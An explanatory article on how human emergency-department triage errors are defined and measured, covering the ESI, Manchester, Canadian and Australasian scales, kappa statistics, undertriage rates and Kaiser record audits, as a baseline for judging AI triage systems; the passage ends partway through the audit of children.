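# Judging AI medical triage against the error rates of human triage

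## Triage scales and the ways a triage decision can be wrong

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments rely on it because patients often arrive faster than staff can treat them. A nurse usually judges the urgency soon after a patient arrives and records it as an acuity level, typically one of four or five. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of this sorting in emergency departments, in the remote monitoring of patients at home, and in chatbots that advise people whether to seek care. Like nurses, they sometimes rate an emergency as something that can wait. Is an AI system that misses some emergencies worse than human triage?

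Judging an AI triage system requires comparing its error rate with that of the people who do the work today, on similar patients and with errors counted in the same way. The human error rate is hard to establish. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, found that earlier estimates for this widely used scale ranged from 12% to 45% of visits, depending in part on what each study counted as an error.

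### What the person at the desk has to go on

The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) allow two to five minutes for the triage assessment and state that its purpose is not to make a diagnosis. In that time the nurse looks at the patient, asks what is wrong, and measures vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen level. Nova Scotia Health's *Understanding Emergency Department wait times and triage* also lists questions about existing illnesses and current medicines. Blood results and scans mostly come later. WACHS's *Triage Procedure*, written for country hospitals in Western Australia, describes triage as a complex decision that nurses make under time pressure, with limited information, about people who generally have no diagnosis yet.

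Triage is not always done by a nurse. Australasian departments may give the job to a trained doctor or a mixed team, and in Nova Scotia a paramedic may do it. In Ontario, triage begins before the patient reaches the hospital. According to *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool*, ambulance paramedics assign a level when they reach the patient and again later in the journey. They assign the first level from memory, because booklets and phone apps are awkward to use in the field. "Human triage" therefore covers people with rather different training and working conditions, and an error rate for one group may not hold for another.

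### The Emergency Severity Index, step by step

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Two emergency physicians devised it in 1998. It has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and the nurse assigns a level by working through four decision points, A to D, in order.

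Take an invented patient, a woman of 63 who walks in after two days of vomiting and cramping pain in the belly.

At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a blood transfusion or an emergency drug. She is awake and talking, with no obvious trouble breathing, so the answer is no. A yes would have put her at level 1 and ended the process.

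At point B, the nurse checks whether the woman could deteriorate soon, is newly confused or drowsy, or is in severe pain or distress. Any of these can put a patient at level 2. The handbook's examples include signs of a stroke, chest pain that might come from the heart, and fever in someone on chemotherapy. The nurse must consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 out of 10 or more, but does not have to assign it. A person with an injured limb may report 10 out of 10 and still be safe to wait if nerves and blood supply are intact. The woman rates her pain at 5 and is not confused or drowsy. Belly pain is hard to judge at this step because its causes range from trivial to lethal. The nurse sees no clear danger sign and moves on.

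At point C the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need before a doctor can decide where she goes next. Any number of blood and urine tests counts as one resource. X-rays, a CT scan, fluids through a vein and injected drugs also count, but tablets, splints and repeat prescriptions do not. A patient who will need no resources is assigned level 5, one who will need one is assigned level 4, and one who will need two or more is assigned level 3. This woman will need blood tests, fluids and probably an anti-nausea injection, so she is at level 3 for now.

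At point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. For adults, the limits are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. Her heart rate is 118 and her breathing rate is 24. Something may be wrong that her appearance does not show, so the nurse moves her up to level 2. If the nurse had skipped the measurements, the patient would have stayed at level 3 and gone back to the waiting room.

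Interpreting these numbers still takes judgment. In one of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old woman with belly pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs, and the correct decision is to leave her at level 3. Conversely, a very sick patient can have a reassuring heart rate if they take beta blockers, a common class of heart drug that slows the pulse.

Levels 1 and 2 of the ESI indicate danger, whereas the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5 is mostly a forecast of workload. A nurse makes an ESI error by giving level 5 to a man who turns out to need an X-ray, or by giving level 3 to a woman in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection. A study that reports one overall percentage of wrong levels counts both kinds of error in the same figure.

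Some triage levels are wrong because of crowding in the department rather than clinical misjudgment. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose a level based on available beds, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient for the same reason. It calls this pressure dangerous, and in the 2023 version of the scale it removed wording that had encouraged nurses to consider beds.

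### How the other scales differ

Three other five-level scales are in wide use, and unlike the ESI each attaches a maximum wait to each level.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, starts from the patient's complaint. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* describes 52 flowcharts with names such as "Headache" or "Shortness of breath". The nurse picks the chart that fits best and reads down a list of signs, starting with the most urgent. *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* explains that the nurse stops at the first sign the patient has, which sets the urgency level. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) also begins with the complaint. In Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), from Manitoba, the user then adjusts the level with two sets of modifiers, one specific to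 that complaint and one general. The *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report (2025-2026)*, from the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (CAEP), calls the 2025 changes to the Canadian guidelines their most substantial update in over a decade. The committee is also looking into AI support for triage decisions. The Australasian Triage Scale has the simplest form. It lists clinical descriptions for each category, and the patient's single most urgent feature determines the category.

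Target waiting times differ between triage scales. A patient in the third category should see a clinician within 30 minutes in Australia and within 60 under the Manchester system. For the lowest category, the limits are two hours in Australia and four under Manchester. *Emergency Triage*, the Manchester group's book, states that target times are set locally and depend as much on politics as on medicine, particularly at the lower priorities. A "level 3" in one country is therefore a different judgment from a "level 3" in another, and the errors around it differ too.

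### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard, which is the level a study treats as correct. Overtriage means giving a more urgent level than the reference standard. Mistriage covers both.

An undertriaged patient may get worse in the waiting room while treatment for a stroke or a severe infection is delayed. Overtriage harms other patients when the department is full, because someone with a minor problem is seen early, and perhaps given unnecessary tests, while someone sicker waits longer. This harm is easy to overlook because no record connects it to the patient whose triage level was too high.

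How common undertriage looks depends heavily on what one divides by. Here are 100 invented patients, with levels 1 and 2 standing for "emergency":

| | Emergency by the reference standard | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gave level 1 or 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Nurse gave level 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The nurse undertriaged three of the 100 patients, so undertriage among all patients was 3%. All three were among the 10 patients who had an emergency, so undertriage among emergencies was 30%.

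The same table gives sensitivity and specificity, two standard measures of a medical test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the nurse flagged, here 7 in 10, or 70%. The undertriage rate among emergencies is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the nurse did not flag, here 81 in 90, or 90%.

When patients are split in two like this, a short formula connects the rates:

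undertriage among all patients = share of patients with an emergency × (1 − sensitivity)

In the table, undertriage among all patients is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%. If the same nurse worked in a clinic where only 2% of patients have an emergency, and still missed three emergencies in every ten, that rate would fall to 0.6%.

Undertriage as a share of all cases can mislead a reader who compares people with machines, because it depends on how many of the cases are emergencies. Suppose that researchers test an AI system on written cases and make half of them emergencies to include plenty of hard ones. The system misses 10% of the emergencies, so its undertriage among all cases is 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%. It appears more dangerous than the nurse, whose figure is 3%, even though it missed 10% of emergencies and the nurse missed 30%. The system might not do as well on real patients. Comparing the nurse's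 3% of all patients with the AI system's 10% of emergencies is also a mistake, and it too makes the nurse look safer.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. Across 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California, Sax and colleagues counted 3.3% of visits as undertriaged, while about 34% of the patients who went on to need critical treatment had received level 3, 4 or 5. The two figures use slightly different definitions of undertriage, since the 3.3% also includes patients who were given level 2 instead of 1, or level 5 instead of 4. But a newspaper could report either figure as the rate at which nurses undertriage.

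### Agreement, accuracy and outcome

Studies of triage measure three things that are easy to run together.

Agreement means that two people who assess the same patient choose the same level. Researchers also call it inter-rater reliability and often measure it with kappa, a score that corrects for chance matches. Some disagreement is normal, and the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023) accepts that no measure of urgency is perfectly reproducible.

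Accuracy means that the level someone assigns matches the reference standard. In *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, for instance, the standard was the level that two triage experts later settled on for each patient, and a nurse who had chosen a less urgent level had undertriaged. Two nurses can agree and both be inaccurate. A heart attack sometimes causes tiredness and nausea without chest pain, and two nurses might each give such a patient level 3 without hesitation, even though the patient is in danger.

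Outcome is what happened to the patient later, such as the final diagnosis, hospital admission, intensive care, or death. Triage scales measure something else, so the outcome alone does not show whether the triage level was right. *Comparing Older Adults Assigned a Low Acuity Triage Score* notes that the Canadian scale was not built to predict outcomes, although its levels correlate with hospital admission and use of tests. *Drinking from the Holy Grail*, a 2024 review of triage systems, notes that the Australasian scale rates how urgently a person needs help, not necessarily how ill that person is. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar is at level 1 on the ESI but may go home the same day after a dose of glucose. Someone with a slow-growing tumor may be far sicker and still able to wait an hour.

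Chest pain is a common example. A 54-year-old man arrives with heavy pressure behind the breastbone. The nurse assigns him ESI level 2, the level for active chest pain that might come from the heart. The Australasian scale also puts likely cardiac pain in its second category. His heart tracing and blood tests are normal, and the doctor diagnoses acid reflux and sends him home with tablets. A study that used hospital admission as its standard would count him as overtriaged. But the nurse could not have known he had reflux, and he needed to be seen quickly so that tests could rule out a heart attack. Level 2 was correct given the information available at the desk, and a chatbot that sends him to the emergency department should be judged by the same standard.

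Suppose instead the nurse had given him level 4. He waits two hours, the doctor finds reflux, and no harm follows. Given what the nurse knew, the decision was still undertriage, although the outcome makes it look sound and even efficient. Another man with the same pain and the same level might have spent those two hours having a heart attack.

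## Clinicians rating the same cases

Researchers can test how dependable human triage is, without waiting for patient outcomes, by having several clinicians rate the same patients. They have sat two nurses at one desk, sent the same written cases to hundreds of nurses, and asked nurses to rate the same cases again three months later. They mostly report the result as kappa. Published kappas for triage range from about 0.2 to above 0.8, and much of that variation comes from how kappa is calculated rather than from how consistently nurses rate.

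### How kappa works and where it misleads

Two people who assigned levels at random would still agree now and then. Kappa takes that luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term depends on how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose two nurses see the same 100 patients and answer yes or no to one question, whether the patient has an emergency. They agree on 90 of the 100. Here are two invented departments where that happens, with the ten disagreements split five each way in both:

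| | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Department B | 2 | 88 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

In department A, each nurse says yes to 50 patients. By chance, both would say yes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both would say no another 25%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In department B, each nurse says yes to only seven patients. By chance, they would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 87% of patients, nearly always because both said no, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

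The low kappa for department B is still informative, because the two nurses there agreed about only two of the 12 patients whom at least one of them considered an emergency. But a reader who saw only the kappas would think the nurses in B were far more careless than those in A, even though each pair disagreed about ten patients. Kappas from departments with different mixes of patients are not directly comparable.

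Clinicians also disagree when they rate real charts. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* (Howlett and Atkinson, 2012), a trained nurse re-triaged nearly 6,000 patients using records from two separate months at a community emergency department in Canada. The rate of inconsistent triage was 14% in the first month and 16% in the second. Kappa was about 0.60 in both months, and very slightly higher in the second despite the higher rate of inconsistency.

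On a five-level scale there is a further choice to make. Plain kappa treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as no better than one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings, while quadratic weights, the usual choice in triage research, square that number. For example, two hypothetical nurses rate 100 patients, each using every level 20 times. They give the same level to 60 patients and are one level apart on the other 40.

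| Version of kappa | Average penalty observed | Average penalty expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Linear weights | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

The nurses' ratings are identical in all three rows. Random raters would often differ by three or four levels, and squaring gives those gaps much more weight, so raters who only come close to the right level look excellent by comparison.

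Grafstein, Innes and colleagues (2003), in *Inter-rater reliability of a computerized presenting-complaint–linked triage system*, complained that weighted kappa can be high even when raters often choose different triage levels. They pointed to an earlier test of the Canadian scale, *Reliability of the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale*, in which ten physicians and ten nurses read 50 case summaries. The raters chose the same level only 54% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.80. Grafstein and colleagues' own study of live patients found much higher exact agreement, 74%, but a lower weighted kappa of 0.75 with quadratic weights (0.66 unweighted).

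Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. This makes sense when nurses differ over ESI levels 4 and 5, where little more than workload is at stake, but the standard weights give the same credit when they differ over levels 2 and 3. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, prefer unweighted kappa because an error of one level may endanger a critically ill patient.

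Using a different statistic can also change how much agreement the same ratings appear to show. In *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, Yarnold (2014) reanalyzed ratings of 200 patients by ten people, five using the ESI and five the Canadian scale. Earlier analysts had reported almost perfect agreement from the same data, but Yarnold found only moderate agreement. I would not put much weight on the exact result, because the reanalysis came from Yarnold's own company, Optimal Data Analysis, which has an interest in the method.

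Researchers usually translate kappa into words, which adds confusion. On a common scheme, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" or "substantial", but *The reliability of the Australasian Triage Scale* (2015) calls a pooled value of 0.428 substantial.

### What the pooled studies found

That value comes from one of several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many agreement studies into a single figure. Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability of the emergency severity index*, pooled 19 studies from six countries. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017) covers seven studies. Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi (2019), in *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?*, included only studies comparing physicians with nurses. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked only at the triage of children.

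| What the studies covered | Number of studies | Pooled agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 19 | 0.791 | 0.787 to 0.795 |
| Manchester Triage System | 7 | 0.751 | 0.677 to 0.810 |
| Australasian Triage Scale | 6 | 0.428 | 0.340 to 0.509 |
| Nurses compared with physicians | 12 | 0.756 | 0.659 to 0.828 |
| Triage of children, four scales | 13 | 0.727 | 0.650 to 0.790 |

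There are several reasons to doubt the table's apparent ranking of the scales, which puts the ESI first and the Australasian scale far behind.

One problem is that Ebrahimi and colleagues pooled weighted kappas, unweighted kappas and ordinary correlation coefficients as if they were the same statistic. As the worked example showed, one set of ratings can give 0.50 or 0.90 depending on the version of kappa, so a scale will look more reliable if its researchers chose quadratic weights.

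The studies also disagree with each other far more than chance would explain. For children, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated that 99% of the variation reflects real differences between studies. The confidence interval was 0.671 to 0.683 when they assumed that every study was estimating one true value, and it widened to 0.648 to 0.784 when they let the true value differ from study to study. The table's interval for the ESI is less than 0.01 wide, but it is not the range within which a given hospital's nurses will fall.

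By scale, the pediatric results are 0.25 for the Australasian, 0.571 for the Canadian, 0.755 for the Manchester and 0.810 for the ESI. The Manchester figure comes from a single Dutch study with two groups of raters, and all the Canadian studies took place in Canada. Two studies raised the unweighted ESI figure from 0.672 to 0.787. The differences between these results reflect countries, nurses and test cases as much as the scales themselves. The Australasian scale did much better in a Chinese hospital. *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a weighted kappa of 0.731 for nurses there who used it to triage 254 patients on the spot.

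Kappas for the Canadian scale have ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 in individual studies. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, rated nine of the 11 reliability studies it found as low in quality, mainly because their selection of patients and nurses made the results hard to apply elsewhere. Training is part of that problem, because earlier tests of the Canadian scale used nurses who had just taken a course in it. According to *Emergency Department Triage*, a study of experienced Canadian nurses, this probably made agreement look better than it is in daily practice.

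Nurses and physicians seem to agree about as well as nurses agree with one another. This matters when an AI system is judged against physicians, but the evidence is weaker than the pooled figure of 0.756 suggests. In the pediatric studies, the nurse–physician figure was 0.769, with a confidence interval from 0.100 to 0.973, so the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from very poor to nearly perfect.

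A triage scale can have higher agreement between clinicians than another and still have a higher error rate. The Manchester meta-analysis reports pooled agreement of 0.751 and mistriage above 50%, while the Australasian meta-analysis reports agreement of 0.428 and mistriage below 50%.

### Live patients and paper cases

Most of these studies used written cases, or vignettes, because it is hard to have two nurses triage the same sick person. Grafstein and colleagues had pairs of nurses triage the same patients at St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver. A second nurse sat at a dummy terminal beside the nurse on duty, listened to the conversation, and entered a level without seeing the first nurse's choice. Fifteen pairs rated 266 patients. They chose the same level for 196, were one level apart on 53, and two or three levels apart on 17. In 14 of the one-level disagreements, one nurse chose level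 2 and the other level 3.

These nurses picked the patient's complaint from a computer menu that linked it to a preferred triage level, so two nurses who chose the same complaint would usually assign the same level. The second nurse could not ask questions, so both heard the same answers. Nurses working separately might ask different questions and learn different things, and the study could not measure the effect of that. A second nurse was available only when staffing allowed, mostly on afternoons that were not too busy.

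Written cases have a different bias. Raters agree most easily at the extremes, such as a cardiac arrest or a repeat prescription, and least in the middle of the scale. Vignette sets tend to spread cases evenly over the five levels, whereas about 70% of the patients at St. Paul's were at levels 3 and 4. Grafstein and colleagues argue that this makes good agreement easier to achieve with written cases than in a real department.

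Pooled evidence is mixed on whether clinicians agree more when they rate live cases or paper ones. Pishbin and colleagues found that nurses and physicians agreed more on live cases. In the pediatric studies, weighted agreement was 0.709 for live cases and 0.740 for paper cases, a difference well within the uncertainty.

In a more direct comparison, the same nurses rated the same patients in person and on paper. Nine research nurses, working two or three at a time, independently triaged about 90 patients each at two emergency departments. Six months later, each nurse rated written versions of the patients they had seen. Agreement between nurses was 0.90 in person and 0.76 on paper, on a measure that also gives credit for near misses. The average urgency rating also differed between the formats, so using written cases may change the urgency nurses assign as well as how much they agree. Ebrahimi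 and colleagues, who contrast this result with their own, suggest that seeing a patient in person gives the nurse clinical clues that a written case lacks.

### Rating the same case twice

Two nurses may rate a case differently because one is stricter than the other, or because each nurse's own ratings vary. Having each nurse rate the same cases again shows how much of the disagreement comes from this variation.

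In *How reliable is emergency department triage?* (1999), Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues had nurses triage five scripted cases acted out in person, then triage the same five again within six weeks. Twelve nurses completed both rounds, and only four gave all five cases the same levels both times. Repeating all five ratings is a demanding standard, since a nurse who repeats any single rating 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of repeating five in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The overall self-agreement score was 0.757.

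With five cases and 12 nurses, that score could easily have been due to chance, but larger studies have found similar scores. In a 2013 paper, *Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale*, Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues gave ten written cases to 78 nurses at two Ontario hospitals. Thirty-three of the nurses rated the cases again after 90 days. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.74, or 0.83 with quadratic weights. Agreement between different nurses in the first round was 0.70, or 0.79 with quadratic weights. Nurses were therefore only slightly more consistent with themselves than with their colleagues, which suggests that much of the variation in triage would remain if one nurse did all the work, and so does not come from some nurses being stricter than others.

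The wording of the rules made more difference in that study. Agreement was 0.50 on the five cases that depended on 2008 changes to the scale, compared with 0.73 on the five that the older rules covered. All the nurses had completed training in the new rules.

*Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (de Souza, Chianca and colleagues, 2018) retested 153 nurses in Brazil on 28 cases and found that agreement with their own earlier ratings of urgency was 0.70. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* found that trainee doctors repeated their own rating 74% of the time and came within one level of it 97% of the time. They agreed with each other much less, with an unweighted kappa just under 0.30.

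*Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, a commentary on a comparison of the ESI with a French scale, quotes test–retest kappas of 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students, far below those in the other studies. The commentary attributes the low agreement partly to the written cases. If a case leaves out a vital sign or a symptom, the reader has to imagine it, and may imagine something different the next time. The kappas were also unweighted, which accounts for part of the gap.

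### Tests against an answer key

Agreement studies have no correct answer to compare clinicians' ratings with. To measure accuracy, researchers have used practice cases from the training handbooks, for which the scale's developers had already set the correct level.

In the best-known test of this kind, 87 ESI-trained nurses from emergency departments in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States rated a standard set of cases published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. On average they chose the official level for 59.2% of the cases, and overall accuracy did not differ by country or experience. They correctly rated 76.4% of medium-acuity cases, 54% of low-acuity cases and 44.1% of high-acuity cases. They also rated 46.9% of cases about children correctly, compared with 66.2% of cases about adults.

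Errors at the ends of a triage scale can go only one way. A nurse who misrates a level 1 case has undertriaged it, and a nurse who misrates a level 5 case has overtriaged it. Low accuracy at both ends therefore means that nurses were rating these cases too close to the middle.

Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) report the direction of the errors at each triage level in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*. They tested 69 nurses from four hospitals in German-speaking Switzerland on 30 translated handbook cases. The nurses had an hour, or two minutes a case, and could consult a printed copy of the ESI. They chose the official level 59.6% of the time, almost the same as in the three-country test. They undertriaged 26.8% of the cases and overtriaged 13.6%.

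| Correct level by the answer key | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 42.8% | 57.2% | not possible |
| 2 | 47.8% | 50.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 12.6% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 63.2% | not possible | 36.8% |

These nurses were experienced, and 78% felt confident or very confident about their answers. Neither postgraduate training nor years in emergency nursing made a measurable difference, but the hospital did, at least for the sickest patients (level 1). Nurses at one of the larger hospitals recognized 53.6% of the level 1 cases, while nurses at one of the smaller ones recognized 14.1%. Jordi and colleagues suggest that staff at smaller hospitals see fewer such patients, and note that only the larger hospitals ran regular refresher training.

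The nurses placed between about 25% and 54% of the emergency cases at level 3 or below. The lower figure assumes that whenever they undertriaged a level 1 case, they gave it level 2, which still recognizes an emergency. The higher figure assumes that they gave all of those cases level 3 or below. The table therefore does not quite support the conclusion that nurses miss half of all emergencies.

The 26.8% undertriage rate also depends on the choice of cases. Twelve of the 30 cases (40%) were at level 1 or 2, compared with about 12% of patients in Vancouver. Applying the Swiss error rates to the Vancouver mix of patients lowers undertriage among all patients from 27% to about 15% and raises accuracy from 60% to about 67%. This conversion is rough because the Vancouver levels come from the Canadian scale.

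Brazilian nurses did better on the Manchester system. In the study by de Souza and colleagues, 361 nurses gave the official level to an average of 21.7 of the 28 cases, or 78%. Undertriage was again most common among urgent patients, at 27% for the second-highest level. The selection of cases and nurses probably raised the scores. The researchers kept only the 28 of 40 training cases in which three specialists agreed that the clues pointed clearly to the right level. They also invited more than 6,000 nurses by email, and the few who replied may have been more motivated than the rest.

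### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The nurses in the Swiss and three-country tests agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the answer key. Both research teams measured agreement among the nurses with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like weighted kappa but can handle any number of raters. It was 0.78 in Switzerland and 0.73 in the three-country test, values that many researchers would accept as good, even though about 40% of the answers were wrong. Alpha was high partly because it gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, and partly because nearly all the nurses gave the same wrong answer to some cases.

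One of the Swiss cases described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever. The answer key put the patient at level 1, but only one of the 69 nurses did. The other 68 may have made the same dangerous mistake, or the case may have been flawed. Jordi and colleagues allow for both, noting that nurses with similar training may make similar mistakes. Two experts who reviewed the cases that nurses most often got wrong thought it debatable whether this patient needed an immediate lifesaving intervention. They also found faults in other cases. In a case of bleeding from the gut, the translators had described the patient's stool with a German expression for a normal color. In another, nurses at one hospital could correctly count a resource that the handbook did not, because their hospital required a blood sample before any psychiatric referral.

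Gerdtz (2024), in *Emergency Triage Education Kit, 2nd edition, scenario validation final report*, measured how often nurses agreed on the cases that Australia uses to train its triage nurses. Fifty-one nurses with an average of ten years' triage experience each rated about half of the 237 cases. The research team had already revised the cases once after comments from expert nurses, but at least 70% of the raters chose the same triage level in only 132 of them. Kappa was 0.49 for one half of the set and 0.46 for the other. It was lowest for cases of psychological distress and disturbed behavior, at 0.37 and 0.25.

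Gerdtz recommends the 132 agreed cases for both teaching and examinations, and the other 105 only for discussion with an experienced nurse. That is sensible for training. Kappa on the agreed cases alone rises to between 0.61 and 0.65, as one would expect after removing the cases people disagreed about. An examination built from those cases would leave out the patients who are hardest to triage. It would make nurses look more consistent than they are, and would give an AI system that took it the same advantage.

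Written cases give every clinician the same information, and researchers can reuse them in another country or with an AI system. They can also show whether a nurse knows the rules of the triage scale, without a crowded waiting room affecting the result. But they don't test whether the nurse would notice signs in person, such as gray skin or a patient who cannot finish a sentence, or would think to ask the questions whose answers the cases supply. There is also no queue, so a nurse who is unsure can choose a more urgent level without making other patients wait longer.

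Some recent work judges triage by patient outcomes rather than by agreement or answer keys. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, reviewed studies of how well the ESI identifies critically ill adults. Researchers commonly define this group as patients who die soon after the visit or are admitted to intensive care. These outcomes matter to patients, but they are not the same as urgency at triage.

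Nurses also score higher when experts check their decisions on real patients. Jordi and colleagues cite such studies with accuracy between 77% and 94%, compared with 60% in their own test. Real departments have fewer of the very urgent cases that nurses found hardest on paper. The checking is also less strict. In one early ESI study, the expert worked from the triage nurse's own assessment, and so could not catch anything the nurse had failed to notice or write down.

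## Triage errors found in hospital records

Hospital records show what care each patient later needed, so researchers can compare it with the triage level the nurse chose. They can do this for millions of patients instead of a few dozen written cases. The largest audits of this kind come from Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 21 emergency departments in northern California.

### How the Kaiser audit defined an error

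Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million adult visits from 2016 to 2020, too many for experts to re-triage by hand, so they wrote rules that a computer could apply to electronic records. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on the rules through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel works toward agreement over several rounds.

The panel first sorted treatments by how critical they are. The top group contains lifesaving measures taken within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, giving a blood transfusion, or moving the patient to intensive care or an operating room. This group also includes death in the department. The second group contains the same measures taken after the first hour, plus noninvasive breathing support and a further list of critical drugs. Two lower groups contain less critical treatments.

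The computer then compared the ESI level with the treatments and with the number of types of resource the patient used:

| Level the nurse gave | Undertriaged if the patient | Overtriaged if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | used fewer than two types of resource and had no treatment in the top two groups |
| 2 | had a top-group treatment | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | had a treatment in the top two groups | used fewer than two types of resource |
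| 4 | used two or more types of resource, had any listed treatment, or went into hospital | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, had any listed treatment, or went into hospital | not possible |

These rules can mark a sound decision as an error. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden, severe headache, and the nurse gives her level 2 because she may be bleeding around the brain. A CT scan is normal and she goes home with tablets. She used only one type of resource, so the computer labels her overtriaged. The nurse reasoned the same way about the man with chest pain and acid reflux described earlier, but his level 2 would count as correct because he had two types of resource, a heart tracing and blood tests.

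The team read more than 400 charts while refining the rules, then tested the final version on 200 randomly chosen visits. Two clinicians read each chart without seeing the computer's result. The reviewers agreed with the computer 96% of the time, and the disagreements involved things that electronic records capture poorly, such as pain, long consultations and social problems. But the reviewers were the eight people who had written the rules, so their agreement is good evidence that the computer applied the rules as intended, and weaker evidence that other clinicians would accept them.

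### Several undertriage rates from one set of visits

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of adult visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. Sensitivity was 65.9% for patients who had a treatment in the top two groups.

The table adds three other undertriage rates from the same records to the 3.3% and 34% compared earlier:

| What counts as undertriage | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
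| Any undertriage under the rules | all visits | 3.3% |
| Undertriage that Sax and colleagues call meaningful, mostly critically ill patients at level 3 or 4 | all visits | 1.1% |
| Level 3, 4 or 5 for a patient who had a treatment in the top two groups | all patients who had one | 34.1% |
| Any level below 1 for a patient who had a lifesaving measure within an hour | all patients who had one | 60.9% |
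| Level 3, 4 or 5 for a patient who had a lifesaving measure within an hour | all patients who had one | 14.1% |

The published counts imply that only about 3% of the adults had a treatment in the top two groups. Undertriaging about a third of them adds about 1 percentage point (0.03 × 0.34) to the undertriage rate among all patients. Most of the remaining undertriage matters less clinically, such as when a patient assigned level 4 needed two types of test instead of one.

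Most of the patients behind the 60.9% figure were at level 2, which still marks them as emergencies, so the figure is less alarming than it looks on its own. Nurses put 86% of the patients with the most immediate needs at level 1 or 2. Most of the critically ill patients they missed were in the second group, whose treatment came later or was less drastic.

One treatment in that group shows how hard the misses are to interpret. Nearly 12,000 patients at level 3 received a concentrated sugar solution, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. These patients made up about a fifth of all meaningful undertriage. More than half of them were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a tablet that lowers blood sugar. Some may have been well at triage and become ill while waiting. Sax and colleagues suggest that a level 2 rating might have led to earlier glucose checks and meals. Other misses were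 plainly dangerous, such as assigning level 4 to stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and level 3 to patients in septic shock who needed a ventilator.

The Kaiser sensitivity is lower than most. Wandl and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of about 82% for both early deaths and intensive care admissions, with individual studies ranging from 46% to 100%. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since a patient can need the sugar solution without dying or going to intensive care. Nearly nine in ten of the pooled studies also took place in academic hospitals, while Kaiser's departments are in community hospitals.

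### The audit of children

In *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), the Kaiser team repeated its analysis with about a million visits by children. Nurses had chosen the correct level for 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

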